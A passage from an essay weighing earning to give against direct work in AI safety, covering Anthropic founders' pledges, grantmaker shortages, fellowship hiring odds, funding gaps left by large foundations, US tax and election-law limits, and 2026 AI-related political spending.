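Forecasts of the founders' giving changed even faster. In March 2026, Transformer valued their pledges at $37.8 billion, based on investors' $380 billion valuation of Anthropic the month before. By October, *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) had put the founders' shares at about $99 billion, and the listing had then raised the value of their pledges to $112 billion. The pledges gained value because investors became willing to pay about four times as much for the company over those eight months, not because the founders promised more. That price could fall just as quickly.

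### Is this FTX again?

In 2021 the movement counted $16.5 billion held by the founders of one young company. At the listing price, the Anthropic founders' pledges were worth nearly seven times as much. In both cases the money was mostly in shares that the owners couldn't sell at once, and the largest promises were voluntary.

A large holder also can't sell everything at the quoted price. The founders have pledged about 1.35 billion shares, more than Anthropic sold in its listing, the largest ever. All the charitable commitments together are almost three times the size of that sale. Selling a tenth of them a year shouldn't be a problem, but selling them all quickly would probably push the price down and reduce the donations.

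The differences between Anthropic and FTX are mostly in Anthropic's favour. FTX's value came from a private funding round, while thousands of investors now trade Anthropic's shares every day and can read its accounts. Transformer notes that Anthropic has a real product and revenue. Kaufman told Transformer that even if the AI industry collapsed, donations from honestly earned shares would be safe from the kind of clawbacks that followed FTX's bankruptcy. Grantees might have to plan for smaller gifts in future, but they could keep the money they had already received.

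The money is also spread among more donors than it was at FTX, where a few founders made nearly all of the promises and one man's crimes ended them. Roughly half of Anthropic's staff take part in the programme, and many will choose charities themselves. They may still make similar choices, because many of them know each other and share a view of AI. Critics worry that they will avoid groups that want to slow their employer down.

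However, a fall in AI shares would affect several funders at once. The OpenAI Foundation's wealth is also in AI shares. Moskovitz and Tuna were early investors in Anthropic and moved their stake into a nonprofit in 2025, so some of the money behind the field's largest existing funder may also depend on Anthropic's share price. AI safety groups experienced something similar in 2022, when FTX collapsed and Meta's shares fell. A charity supported by Anthropic's employees, its founders and the OpenAI Foundation would be exposed to the same risk through all three donors, whereas a dentist who gives it $30,000 a year would still have her salary after a crash.

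## What is scarce when money is plentiful?

In spring 2026 Coefficient Giving set out to hire more than ten grantmakers and senior generalists for its work on AI and biological risks. It said in its hiring notice that the biggest bottleneck was people rather than funding, because staff had more promising projects than they could assess. In such a field, a grantmaker who finds good uses for money that would otherwise sit unspent may add much more than someone who earns to give.

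### How much does one grantmaker add?

The most specific figures come from *three things that surprised me about technical grantmaking*, which Jake Mendel (2025) wrote a year after joining Coefficient Giving's technical AI safety team. The team made $40 million in grants in 2024 and over $140 million in 2025, while its headcount tripled. By then it had three grant investigators, so each accounted for about $47 million. The team thought its impact per dollar had stayed about the same. If so, it had probably been missing a lot of good projects when it was smaller.

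That condition is hard to check. Many of the new grants were only months old when Mendel wrote, and the grantmakers were judging their own grants. According to 80,000 Hours, AI safety grantmakers rely mostly on rules of thumb, gut feeling and conversations with peers, and less on calculations an outsider could follow. The growth in staff also may not have caused the growth in grants, since a funder that decides to triple its spending will hire people to do it.

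Mendel's best evidence is a single case. Jason Gross asked him for $10,000 to pay for the computing in an experiment. Mendel encouraged him to think bigger instead of just funding the experiment, and after several conversations gave Gross and Rajashree Agrawal $1 million to try to found something ambitious. They started Theorem, a company that works on mathematical proofs that software behaves as intended, and they say they would have been very unlikely to aim so high without the grant.

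Luke Muehlhauser, formerly MIRI's chief executive and now a managing director at Coefficient Giving, made the boldest claim in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (May 2026), writing that a new AI grantmaker would likely move more than $30 million in the first year, and plausibly more than $100 million. The notice for the same hiring round gave an average of over $10 million a year per grantmaker. Julian Hazell, a former Coefficient Giving grantmaker, has estimated that only 30 to 60 people in the world do this work for AI safety. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of the evidence on hiring, repeats his estimate. If those people moved $1 billion a year in total, each would move an average of $17 million to $33 million, so Muehlhauser's lower figure is at least possible.

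Mendel and Muehlhauser were both recruiting when they wrote, so they had a reason to tell applicants that the job matters. Hazell had just left to join another funder. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* warns that its section on grantmakers depends heavily on posts by Coefficient Giving staff.

Even if the $30 million is right, it overstates what the new hire adds. Muehlhauser says that without her the money would usually sit for another year, so her contribution is to get it spent a year sooner. Suppose a year's delay reduces what a grant achieves by a fifth. Moving $30 million a year sooner is then worth $6 million, or 48 times the $125,000 that Kaufman could give away. If the delay reduces it by only 2 percent, because the danger is further off, she adds $600,000, still nearly five times what Kaufman could give. Her salary and her manager's time would lower both figures, but not by enough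 to make donating the better choice for someone who already has the job offer.

The calculation assumes that nobody else would have moved the money. When Mendel got his offer, he was told that he was the last candidate, with nobody left to ask if he declined. MacAskill's Sophie, by contrast, had a runner-up who was nearly as good.

### Why not just write bigger cheques?

The blogger Scott Alexander replied to Muehlhauser that he could name five organisations able to use another $10 million each. He also pointed to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which hires people for a month or two to distribute millions of dollars and has sometimes hired him. He argued that Coefficient Giving could do the same if this works, and that the fund should stop if it doesn't.

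Muehlhauser gave several reasons why a good organisation might still be short of money. Some wanted a wider range of funders. Others could use more money well, but not well enough to meet Coefficient Giving's standard. Some had received a grant recently, and staff didn't have time to reassess them every few months. Others were waiting in a queue. Only the last two reasons involve a shortage of staff. Hiring more grantmakers wouldn't help a group that falls below the standard, but another donor could.

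He added that most of the new staff time on his team would go to "active grantmaking", in which the grantmaker decides what organisation should exist and finds somebody to start it. This takes far more time per dollar than answering applications. It also means the case for hiring grantmakers depends on how well they get new projects started.

One reader tested the claimed shortage of grantmakers with a rough count. About 1,400 people work on AI safety and there are 50 grantmakers, so each grantmaker has 28 workers to cover, or about three organisations of ten people. That load doesn't sound impossible, especially as many of the 1,400 work for companies or governments and need no grants. A Coefficient Giving grantmaker answered that the count was too low, and that it should cover the people who could be working on AI safety if somebody funded them. The reader replied that this could include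 almost everyone alive.

The grantmaker is right that counting the existing workforce is a mistake if a grantmaker's job is to enlarge it. But the evidence then has to show that grantmakers do this well, and most of that evidence consists of success stories chosen by grantmakers. Another reader, who had done some work incubating projects, had found it usually more effective to start one project than to get other people to start a couple, because it is hard to pass on a vision and to find a talented person who isn't already busy.

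Coefficient Giving's subsequent grantmaking partly supports Alexander. *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that the organisation committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million. Staff had shortened their investigations, and a typical grant now needed active approval from only one person besides the investigator. They had also started making much larger grants. Most of the organisation's AI and biosecurity grants over $20 million date from 2026, including $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research group led by Geoffrey Irving. Twelve days after the first conversation, the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman got $10 million towards an institute that will encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety.

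A funder can give away far more money without a matching increase in staff if it is willing to check less and make larger grants to teams it trusts. Coefficient Giving still says staff time is its main constraint. That may well be true of finding unknown founders, but it was less true of giving more money to well-known groups.

### How the shortage became career advice

80,000 Hours added AI safety grantmaking to its recommended careers in August 2026, after several funders said they were worried about finding enough staff. It thinks that even doubling annual giving from the 2026 level would require dozens of new grantmakers, and that the job may be the best way for people well suited to it to have a social impact.

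The profile argues that philanthropy isn't an efficient market. A good project can go unnoticed, and a late grant may be useless because the founder has taken another job. Catherine Brewer of Coefficient Giving describes two researchers who were leaving a major AI lab and had other offers. She thinks they probably wouldn't have started their organisation if the decision had been slower. The profile also warns about adverse selection, meaning that a proposal may still be unfunded because other funders had good reasons to refuse it.

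The profile's attempt to quantify the benefit is much weaker. Coefficient Giving aims for grants that help people at least 2,000 times as much per dollar as a gift to someone earning $50,000 a year. The author admits in a note that the organisation applies this test only to global health and wellbeing, but infers that its AI grants must be comparable, or it wouldn't make them. That shows what Coefficient Giving believes about its grants, which was not in dispute. The author discloses having worked for Coefficient Giving.

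The job is hard to get. Applicants need to understand AI safety, and preferably to have worked in it. They also need good judgement about people, which a record of good hires might show. 80,000 Hours suggests starting in another role in the field, or bringing expertise in something like cybersecurity and learning the rest. It also recommends practising by evaluating real organisations, as Michael Dickens does when he publishes detailed accounts of how he chooses where to donate. This is one of the few ways earning to give prepares someone for direct work, because choosing one's own donations carefully is a small version of the job.

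The drawbacks of grantmaking would put off many researchers. Most of the work is confidential, so a grantmaker has little to show a later employer outside the field. Applicants flatter her, people can lose their jobs if she refuses to renew a grant, and the funder can overrule her. "Dozens" of openings is also a small number for an adviser with a large audience.

In February 2026, Sam Anschell, who works at an effective altruist organisation and helps run a university group, had argued more broadly that it was a great time to move into direct work. He expected Anthropic's staff and other donors to bring in much more money. He thought it would be especially valuable to found an organisation or pilot a project that could later absorb large sums. People who start now will also have some experience by the time the money arrives, when experienced staff may be scarce. He planned to give his students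 the same advice.

Anschell thought earning to give would matter less. He wrote that if a cause has twice as much money, the next project might be only half as cost-effective. In the formula used earlier, with *a* at 0.5, doubling the money reduces the value of the next dollar by only 29 percent. The reduction approaches half only as *a* approaches zero, which means output depends almost entirely on people. Anschell's advice is therefore strongest for someone who already believes that people are the limiting factor.

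His argument about timing is stronger. An organisation can't hire and train fifty people in the month a donation arrives, and Coefficient Giving likewise says that resources received today are worth more than those arriving in two years. Later in 2026 it launched Project Tailwind to find and fund founders of ambitious AI safety projects, and said many staff at AI companies could do more good by starting their own. It is less certain that founders are scarce. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* found only anecdotal evidence of a shortage, and no incubator that had reported a lack of promising founders.

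### Fifteen hundred applicants and too few hires

Muehlhauser wrote that Coefficient Giving had extended its deadline because too few people had applied. A rejected applicant later posted the organisation's email to those it turned down. According to the email, it had received over 1,500 applications, up to 150 for each role. The applicant concluded that the bottleneck was imaginary.

Both statements can be true, since some people will have applied in the extra week and a funder may count only those who come close to its standard. But readers who saw the appeal and spent an evening on the form had reason to feel misled. Muehlhauser said that Coefficient Giving would rather leave a post empty than hire someone below its standard, partly because managers' time is scarce too. He added that generalist posts often suit people straight out of university, but that Coefficient Giving can take on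 only so many of them before it needs more experienced managers. Several readers thought this was a poor reason to leave millions of dollars unspent, and one told him to hire managers first. Mendel had conceded that his team might be making the wrong trade-off.

The same pattern shows up in research. MATS, a nonprofit that runs an AI safety research fellowship, received about 2,200 applications for summer 2026, according to its *B2 — Stream–applicant matching* (2026). It made about 120 offers, one for every 18 applicants, and 108 people accepted. Many fellowships take fewer than 3 percent of applicants, according to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, yet some leave places unfilled.

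Those who get in must compete again for jobs. The fellowships should produce 2,000 to 2,500 graduates in 2026. McAleese (2025), in *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, estimated that the whole field had the equivalent of 1,100 full-time workers, up from 400 in 2022, which is growth of about 40 percent a year. At that rate, the field would add roughly 440 jobs in the following year, or one for every five fellows. The true odds are probably better, because some people complete more than one fellowship, McAleese may have missed staff at AI companies and universities, and funding has grown much faster than 40 percent. MATS reports that 80 percent of its earlier alumni went on to work in AI safety, but it is among the most prestigious programmes.

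MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025 to find out why organisations that want to grow reject so many people. The main reason was a shortage of supervisors. Suppose a group has three senior researchers, each of whom can supervise four juniors. Once it has twelve juniors, even a talented thirteenth would add very little, and so would a donation to pay their salary. A fourth senior researcher would do her own research and supervise four more juniors, so the group can be desperate for staff while rejecting two hundred graduates.

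Scarce supervision also makes mistakes more damaging, so employers want proof that a candidate can work alone. They most trust a recommendation from somebody they know who has worked with the candidate. One interviewee dismissed ordinary academic references, saying that every professor calls their students brilliant. Relying on personal recommendations favours people who already have contacts in the field, and it probably means that employers miss good outsiders. In 80,000 Hours' *Our top tips for becoming a better applicant*, a hiring manager recalls being certain that some of the bland applications came from people worth interviewing, but having no time to find out which because there were 500 to read.

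Mentors may be less scarce than the interviews suggest. MATS's *Summer 2025* reports that 115 people applied to mentor that cohort, which had 57 mentors for 98 fellows. Either about half of the applicants weren't good enough to mentor, or something other than the supply of mentors limited the programme.

The evidence is thinner for jobs outside research. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* describes heads of operations and chiefs of staff as particularly hard to find, because the candidates tend to be either committed juniors or experienced people with no interest in AI risk. A good head of operations may allow an organisation to hire several more researchers. The review also mentions a few organisations that had been looking for a leader for a long time, but there are no figures on how many such posts are empty. There is also almost nothing public on what policy groups need. The review says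 there are hardly any pools of experienced fieldbuilders, the people who recruit and train others, outside the AI safety community. A commenter found this astounding and pointed to the Sierra Club, which has been organising environmentalists for 130 years and has chapters in every American state.

When ten of 1,500 applicants are hired, the average applicant has about a 0.7 percent chance. If a grantmaker adds $6 million, as in the earlier example, that chance is worth about $40,000, so a few hours on the application are well spent. But an accountant with no background in AI safety has a lower chance than average. She could spend a year applying without success, a year in which her donations would have been useful.

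### Can money buy research without researchers?

If AI systems can do the research, a funder short of people could buy computing instead. Some funding already goes to computing. MATS (2026) offered its autumn fellows $8,000 a month for computing on top of a $5,000 stipend, so computing makes up more than three fifths of this money. Coefficient Giving encourages its grantees to plan larger computing budgets, although it gives no total. These budgets don't measure spending on automated research, because they also pay for experiments on AI models that researchers would have to run anyway.

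In interviews with MATS, some teams at leading AI companies said that AI had completely changed their processes in three years, and that they were moving towards agents that write entire features on their own. Senior engineers got much more out of these tools than junior ones, who tended to accept bad code that somebody later had to rewrite. Organisations expected to need fewer people for junior technical work within two to five years. Coding agents have improved a great deal since those interviews, so the change may come sooner.

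*Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, a January 2026 Cognitive Revolution interview with Ryan Kidd of MATS, covered the other side of the same shift, in which coding agents were starting to lower the engineering barrier to AI research. When almost anybody can run an experiment, the ability to run one is no longer much of a qualification, and choosing the right experiment matters more.

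This could reverse the earlier engineer's choice. She took the job once her work was worth $200,000 a year and her donation only $150,000. Suppose that AI agents could do the same work for $120,000 a year more than her salary. Keeping her would then be worth at most $120,000 a year to the nonprofit, which is less than her donation, so she should go back to donating.

If a senior researcher can direct ten AI agents where she used to direct four juniors, she can put more money to good use, and the field needs her more. Cheap AI labour therefore raises the value of both donations and experienced researchers, while lowering the value of beginners. It also makes it harder for beginners to gain experience, because the routine work that used to train them is automated first.

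AI can save assessors' time too. For its summer 2026 cohort, MATS used a language model to screen out clearly unsuitable applicants and score the rest. On its main research track, research skills made up half of the score, technical ability 35 percent and soft skills 15 percent, and roughly the top 600 applicants went forward. Human mentors then ranked the applicants and chose the fellows. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reports that many people who run such programmes distrust AI for reviewing CVs. Finding out whether they are right would take some years of tracking rejected applicants. It is harder for a grantmaker to judge whether a founder will cope with a staff of forty than to screen applications.

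### What can go wrong when funders hurry

Muehlhauser wondered whether the Survival and Flourishing Fund's temporary assessors would have made some of their choices differently with more time and context. The same question now applies to Coefficient Giving's shorter investigations. In the earlier example, a year's delay cost a fifth of the value of $30 million in grants, so making them a year sooner was worth $6 million. That gain disappears if hurrying makes the grants a fifth worse.

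Some grants do more harm than good. Grantmakers told 80,000 Hours that they regretted funding advocacy that set off a political backlash and poor research that discredited a promising approach. Coefficient Giving says it puts impact ahead of moving money and expects to keep refusing many good proposals. These intentions are reassuring, but the results of the 2026 grants won't be known for years.

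Part of the new money will also go to paying the same people more. Coefficient Giving encourages its strongest grantees to offer higher salaries to compete for top talent. The field gains little if higher salaries only move researchers from one nonprofit to another, and most new founders also leave useful work to start their organizations.

Fast growth also leaves organisations exposed to funding shortfalls. Epoch AI, which publishes data on AI progress, is roughly tripling its capacity with $68 million from Coefficient Giving over three years, more than double what it received in the previous four. Redwood Research, which works on controlling AI systems that might act against their developers, got over $70 million for two years. Coefficient Giving wants its grantees to be ready for the new donors it expects. If those donors don't come, these larger organisations will all turn to the same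 funder for renewals at about the same time, and some of their staff could end up like the people who left secure jobs before FTX collapsed.

A candidate can learn a lot about that risk by asking how many months of salary the employer already has in the bank. Someone who joins Epoch early in its grant has up to three years before the money must be replaced, while a MATS fellow who resigns from a trading firm to join the program has ten weeks.

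## Which donations can the largest funders not replace?

A field can have more money than its grantmakers can assess and still leave good work unfunded, because most of the money belongs to a few donors who are unwilling or unable to fund everything. In January 2025, Todd estimated in *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI safety* that over half of philanthropic funding for AI safety came from Good Ventures. Some organisations relied on it for about 80 percent of their money.

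According to Todd, Good Ventures had recently stopped funding many Republican-leaning think tanks, research on whether AI systems could be sentient, outreach to high school students, and the rationality community, which includes LessWrong and MIRI. It also had trouble supporting think tanks outside the US that didn't want to appear influenced by an American organisation. Todd guessed that groups in these categories could reach only about a quarter of the available philanthropic money. He had just helped recommend grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, where he estimated that these groups faced a funding bar 1.5 to 3 times higher. The fund had planned to give at most $15 million in that round, but it gave over $19 million and still left gaps.

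More money at Good Ventures wouldn't have helped these groups. The areas it stopped funding had made up less than 5 percent of its annual giving. Moskovitz explained that every cause he supports takes some of his limited energy, and that he finds it harder to put that energy into causes he isn't convinced by.

A commenter on *lukeprog's quick takes*, a forum thread by Muehlhauser, pointed out that someone who learns that Good Ventures won't fund her niche might sensibly stop working in it and earn to give instead. Her niche is short of money, so Tomasik's rule favors earning to give in her case, even though it favors direct work for most people in the field, where people are scarcer than money.

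Such gaps can close quickly, though. By October 2025 Good Ventures was again willing to consider funding work on digital minds and a wider range of right-of-centre AI policy work. Todd had named FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, and MATS among the groups that could use more money. According to *Stop donating to AI safety research*, a 2026 essay, FAR.AI raised over $30 million in 2025 and MATS received nearly $40 million from Coefficient Giving. Anyone who had spent that year retraining for a trading job to fund these groups would have been too late to fill the gap.

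### Two to five times as cost-effective?

Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) states that the organization's staff can typically point other donors to gifts that are 2 to 5 times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal AI safety funding.

They gave four reasons for the estimate but no calculation. Good Ventures turns down some excellent opportunities. Many groups, especially in policy, need a mix of funders to be credible; for example, conservative groups benefit from having conservative donors, and European groups from having European donors. Other funders may notice things that Coefficient Giving misses. Finally, the whole field has too little money for the size of the risks. That last reason may be true, but it can't support the estimate, because a shortage of money across the field makes Good Ventures' next dollar more valuable too.

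The second reason includes an implicit match. Some groups want less than half of their money to come from Good Ventures, so each outside dollar allows them to accept roughly one more from it. This sounds like a doubling, but the matching dollar has to come from somewhere. Suppose the group does *v* times as much good per dollar as the grant Good Ventures would otherwise make. The outside dollar achieves v, and the matching dollar achieves v but gives up 1 elsewhere:

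Value of the outside dollar = v + (v − 1) = 2v − 1

If the group is no better than Good Ventures' other options, v is 1 and the match adds nothing. The outside dollar is worth 2 if the group is 1.5 times as good as those options, and 5 if it is three times as good. The match would add more if Good Ventures would otherwise have left its dollar unspent.

The staff see both sets of opportunities, so they are well placed to compare them, and saying that other people's money does more good than their main funder's does little to flatter them. But they were also recruiting donors, and outsiders cannot check their figure. They compared the best gifts they could find for a new donor with the last grants Good Ventures would make. Each new donor who follows their advice takes some of those gifts, leaving fewer for the next. In 2025 they directed over $200 million from other donors across all causes,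 more than twice the previous year's total, according to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO*.

Their offer of personal advice was also for people giving at least $250,000 a year. A programmer with $50,000 has to choose for herself or follow public recommendations. Todd's range of 1.5 to 3 is a better guide for her, but it applies only to groups that Good Ventures won't or can't fully fund. Todd claimed only that donations that broaden a well-funded group's support would probably do somewhat more good than Good Ventures' own money.

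### What the law allows

Legal limits make some donations hard for the largest funders to replace. A 501(c)(3) nonprofit may do only limited lobbying and may not take part in election campaigns. A 501(c)(4) may lobby without limit, as long as its main purpose is social welfare, but its donors get no tax deduction. Private foundations such as Good Ventures can't give to campaigns, and the law severely restricts their support for lobbying. Most donor-advised funds and company matching programmes don't fund 501(c)(4) work. Coefficient Giving did give $3 million in August 2024 to Americans for Responsible Innovation, which lobbies Congress on AI, but *Stop donating to AI safety research* found no other notable grant of this kind.

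An individual can give to a 501(c)(3) or a 501(c)(4), but can deduct only gifts to the first. Suppose a donor earns $250,000, gives $50,000 to a 501(c)(3), and saves 30 percent in federal and state tax on what she can deduct. Since 2026, donors have had no federal deduction for gifts up to the first 0.5 percent of income, which for her is $1,250. She saves about $14,600, so the gift costs her about $35,400. If she gave that $35,400 to a 501(c)(4) instead, it would have to do about 1.4 times as much good per dollar to match the larger gift.

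Giving to a 501(c)(4) instead of a 501(c)(3) charity costs Anthropic's employees far more than it costs other donors. The company matches only gifts to 501(c)(3) charities, and a longer-serving employee who gives $1 to one moves $4 in total. Counting both the match and a top-rate tax deduction, a 501(c)(4) would have to do about six times as much good per dollar to compete. Donors without a match can therefore expect fewer other donors in political work than in research, even after the employees start giving.

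### Why the number of donors matters

One person may give a candidate at most $3,500 per election, according to the Federal Election Commission's chart *Contribution limits for 2025–2026* (2025). The primary and the general election count separately, so the most anyone can give a candidate over a campaign is usually $7,000.

| Donors | Each could afford | Each may give one candidate | Candidate receives |
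|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billionaire | $10 million | $7,000 | $7,000 |
| 20 engineers | $50,000 | $7,000 | $140,000 |
| 150 researchers | $7,000 | $7,000 | $1,050,000 |

The billionaire has about ten times as much to give as all the researchers together, but the candidate gets 150 times as much from the researchers because each donor can give a candidate at most $7,000. No foundation can make up the difference, however rich it is. Still, the cap is a weak argument for earning to give, since a researcher who saves $7,000 can give a candidate as much as a hedge fund manager can. Earning more only lets the manager support more candidates, and with $35,000 she could give the maximum to five.

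Company political action committees (PACs), which pool employees' money for candidates, work in a similar way. Anthropic set one up in April 2026. Employees can give it up to $5,000 each per year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026). If 500 employees gave the maximum, the PAC would raise $2.5 million a year, no matter how much their shares were worth.

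Rich donors can get around the cap through super PACs, which may raise unlimited sums but have to spend them independently of the candidates. *The billionaires who spent, won and lost the most at the midterms* (Cameron, 2026) quotes a finding that 1 percent of donors supplied 98 percent of the donations to such outside groups. An engineer's $7,000 therefore makes almost no difference to a super PAC and is more useful in a candidate's own account, where the cap keeps money scarce.

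### What political money bought in 2026

Two networks dominated the AI industry's spending on the 2026 congressional elections. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single national law that overrides state laws. Its largest donors include the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First wants stronger safeguards and has backing from Anthropic.

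Anthropic (2026) gave Public First Action, the network's 501(c)(4), $20 million in February and another $20 million in July. It barred the group from using either gift to influence a candidate's election. Many people had expected the first gift to pay for campaign advertisements. After learning of the restriction, Transformer warned in *Anthropic's donations can't be used to influence elections* that candidates who favoured safeguards might be even more heavily outspent than expected.

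Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) put the group's total at over $80 million by the end of June, when only $20 million of it had come from Anthropic. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also gave $1 million of his own to a Public First super PAC, which could spend it on campaigns. Anthropic's gifts may also have freed other donors' unrestricted money for campaigns, by paying for public education that this money would otherwise have had to cover. Gage's *The AI factions* (2026) counts $44.4 million of election spending by groups that wanted more regulation or opposed the industry, and $27.9 million by the industry's side.

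The most expensive contest was the Democratic primary in New York's 12th district. Alex Bores had co-written the state's main AI safety law, the RAISE Act. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that Leading the Future spent over $8.1 million against him and Public First about $15 million for him. Matching Public First's spending would have taken nearly 4,300 people giving $3,500 each. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so even a Bores victory might have changed policy less than one would expect from the spending.

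After that, both networks became cautious. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found in late October that only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Leading the Future entered three such races and lost all of them, including South Carolina's Senate race, where it had spent $4.8 million. It finished with more than $20 million unspent.

Public First's record depended on party. Gage lists four Democrats it backed who won and four Republicans it backed who lost. The exception was Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska, a Republican who won. In one Florida seat, Public First backed the losing Republican and Leading the Future backed the winning Democrat. Two newer groups that campaign against the industry's influence had 11 general election targets between them, and all of them lost. Both groups opposed the same Ohio senator, so the 11 targets were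 ten people, nine of them Republicans in a year when Democrats gained more than 40 House seats.

Win rates are a poor measure because a group can raise its own by backing favourites. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) shows that the cryptocurrency industry's main super PAC did this. It claimed success in 86 of 93 races but won only 10 of the 18 competitive ones.

Political donations may still be useful. A losing candidate might have done much worse without the money, and politicians may vote differently because they fear the next campaign. But public opinion probably mattered more than either network's advertising. Voters opposed data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures that year. *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports a poll in which 56 percent of voters called AI and data centres a major or crucial factor, though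 more voters named other issues. Hiscott and Hendrycks think it is unclear how much AI affected the races for Congress.

### Giving before the new money arrives

In December 2025, Kaufman considered donating some of his savings before Anthropic's employees gave. He imagined a charity that would receive $1 million from other people that year and $10 million the next. He could give it $200,000 immediately, making its budgets $1.2 million and $10 million, or split the money evenly between the two years, making them $1.1 million and $10.1 million. The second $100,000 would add 9 percent to the budget in the first year but only 1 percent in the second. Charities also take time to grow, so an early gift could help a charity make better use of the larger sums that followed.

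Actual funding grew more slowly than in his example. Coefficient Giving planned to give about two and a half times as much to AI work in 2026 as in 2025. If the number of workers grew by 40 percent, the formula used earlier, with *a* at 0.5, makes a dollar in 2025 worth about a third more than one in 2026:

√(2.5 ÷ 1.4) ≈ 1.34

That is a reason to give in December instead of the following year, but it hardly justifies emptying one's savings. The gain from giving early may be larger now. If the middle estimate of $2.8 billion a year from AI company shares is added to Coefficient Giving's $1 billion, and the workforce again grows by 40 percent, a gift made beforehand does about 1.6 times as much good as one made afterwards.

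Kaufman acknowledged that Anthropic could fail, that a listing could take years, or that the employees might support different causes than he does. Anthropic listed its shares within a year, but lockups will keep most of them off the market until spring 2027. A donor who gave away everything in December 2025 would have had nothing left to give in 2026, when most of the new money had not yet arrived.

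Large funders can also anticipate the new donors. One reader argued that these funders should already be moving their own money to the years when it would do the most good, which would leave individuals less to gain by giving early. Coefficient Giving's faster grantmaking in 2026 reduced that gain, whether or not it was a response to the expected donors. Todd also thought early gifts could be especially valuable, but he acknowledged that large alignment projects might later offer better opportunities than any available in 2025.

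The argument is strongest for a charity that can expand now and that the new donors will support later. It hardly applies to groups those donors will avoid, for which money could be as scarce in 2028 as it is today. These would include groups campaigning to halt AI development if employees are reluctant to fund their employer's critics.

Kaufman's argument weakens the case for choosing a career in earning to give. People who already have savings can donate before the new money arrives, but someone who takes a trading job in 2027 will make most of her donations afterward.

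### From research to advocacy

*Stop donating to AI safety research* advises individuals to move their donations from 501(c)(3) research groups to 501(c)(4) advocacy groups. It argues that AI companies can ignore safety research unless the law requires them to use it. According to the essay, the AI industry spent over $100 million on federal lobbying in 2025, while the Center for AI Safety's Action Fund spent $310,000. In one of its examples, the Senate passed a bill requiring chipmakers to serve American customers before selling to rival countries, but negotiators dropped it after Nvidia lobbied against it.

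The comparison exaggerates how poor the safety side is. Over 500 organisations lobbied on AI in the first half of 2025, and they can't all have been fighting safety rules. The groups the essay recommends include Public First Action, which is well funded, and ControlAI, which accepts only gifts of $100,000 or more, so most people who earn to give can't donate to it.

The author also searched for the word "policy" in 158 grants that Coefficient Giving made in 2025 and counted only three policy grants. A reader named five more, each over $1 million. The author accepted the correction but noted that the recipients seemed to be 501(c)(3) groups, which can do little lobbying.

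The best objection came from another reader, who argued that the difference between research and advocacy matters more than tax status. Groups such as PauseAI and Palisade do advocacy as 501(c)(3) organisations, and the reader thought most of them were short of money too. A donor who supports one of them gets the tax deduction and still funds work that large foundations avoid. The reader was unsure whether lobbying does more good than other advocacy, because outsiders can rarely tell who lobbies well.

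Other evidence also suggests that advocacy lacks money. Dickens, in *Where I Am Donating in 2025* (2025), considers advocacy much more neglected than technical research. A person with five or six years of lobbying experience in Britain replied to the essay that they had seen only one or two suitable jobs in the previous 6 to 12 months. This is consistent with a shortage of money, though one person's search proves little. The Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, had to close. *And the need for more AIS advocacy work* blames both funders who set the bar for advocacy too high and the group's own hiring mistakes, so more money would have solved only part of the problem.

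Some donors also give to politicians. In October 2025, Zach Stein-Perlman, who advises donors in this area, wrote in a comment on *AI policy 501(c)(4) recommendations for individual donors?* that some gifts to politicians and PACs seemed 5 times as impactful as the best 501(c)(4) groups. His comment included no calculation, and the elections a year later did not cleanly test the claim. He offered advice only to US permanent residents with at least $20,000 to give. These gifts are public, which might matter to someone who later wants a government job. A donor's reputation can also hurt the candidate. *Stop donating to AI safety research* argues that Bankman-Fried's backing almost certainly reduced the chances of Carrick Flynn, who ran for Congress and lost.

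### What $50,000 a year can add

Each row of the table shows one option for the donor who earns $250,000, and each option costs her about $35,400 after tax. The last column shows how much Good Ventures would have to spend on its next-best grants to do as much good as her gift.

| Recipient | Amount received | Good done per dollar | Equivalent Good Ventures spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research charity that large funders support fully | $50,000 | 1 | $50,000 |
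| Charity that Good Ventures leaves out | $50,000 | 1.5 to 3 | $75,000 to $150,000 |
| Equally neglected 501(c)(4) | $35,400 | 1.5 to 3 | $53,000 to $106,000 |
| Five candidates, $7,000 each | $35,000 | Unknown | Unknown |

The multipliers come from Todd's impression of one grant round, so they could easily be wrong by half. On the same assumptions, $20,000 a year to a neglected charity is worth $30,000 to $60,000, and $100,000 is worth $150,000 to $300,000. A 501(c)(4) is the better choice only if its work does at least 1.4 times as much good per dollar as the neglected charity's.

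Small gifts have advantages that the table leaves out. Todd thought Coefficient Giving could easily miss new organisations that need less than $250,000, individual researchers, and anyone who needs money quickly. He suggested that donors find such projects early and pass the good ones to Coefficient Giving to expand. At MATS's stipend of $5,000 a month, $20,000 supports a researcher for four months, and $100,000 could pay for much of a new group's first year. But a donor has to know the people well enough to choose them, and someone who works long hours at a trading firm may not. The Secure AI Project, a 501(c)(4), is easier to help. *AI policy 501(c)(4) recommendations for individual donors?* describes it as eager for individual donors at any amount, because having them would show a broader base of support.

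If she gives $50,000 a year to neglected charities at a multiplier of 2, her donation is worth $100,000 a year. Leaders in the 2024 survey valued their first choice for a junior post at $88,737 more than their second choice, which is slightly less than her donation is worth. For a senior post the difference was $455,278, more than even a $100,000 donation at a multiplier of 3 would be worth.

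## Is a job at an AI company a good way to earn to give?

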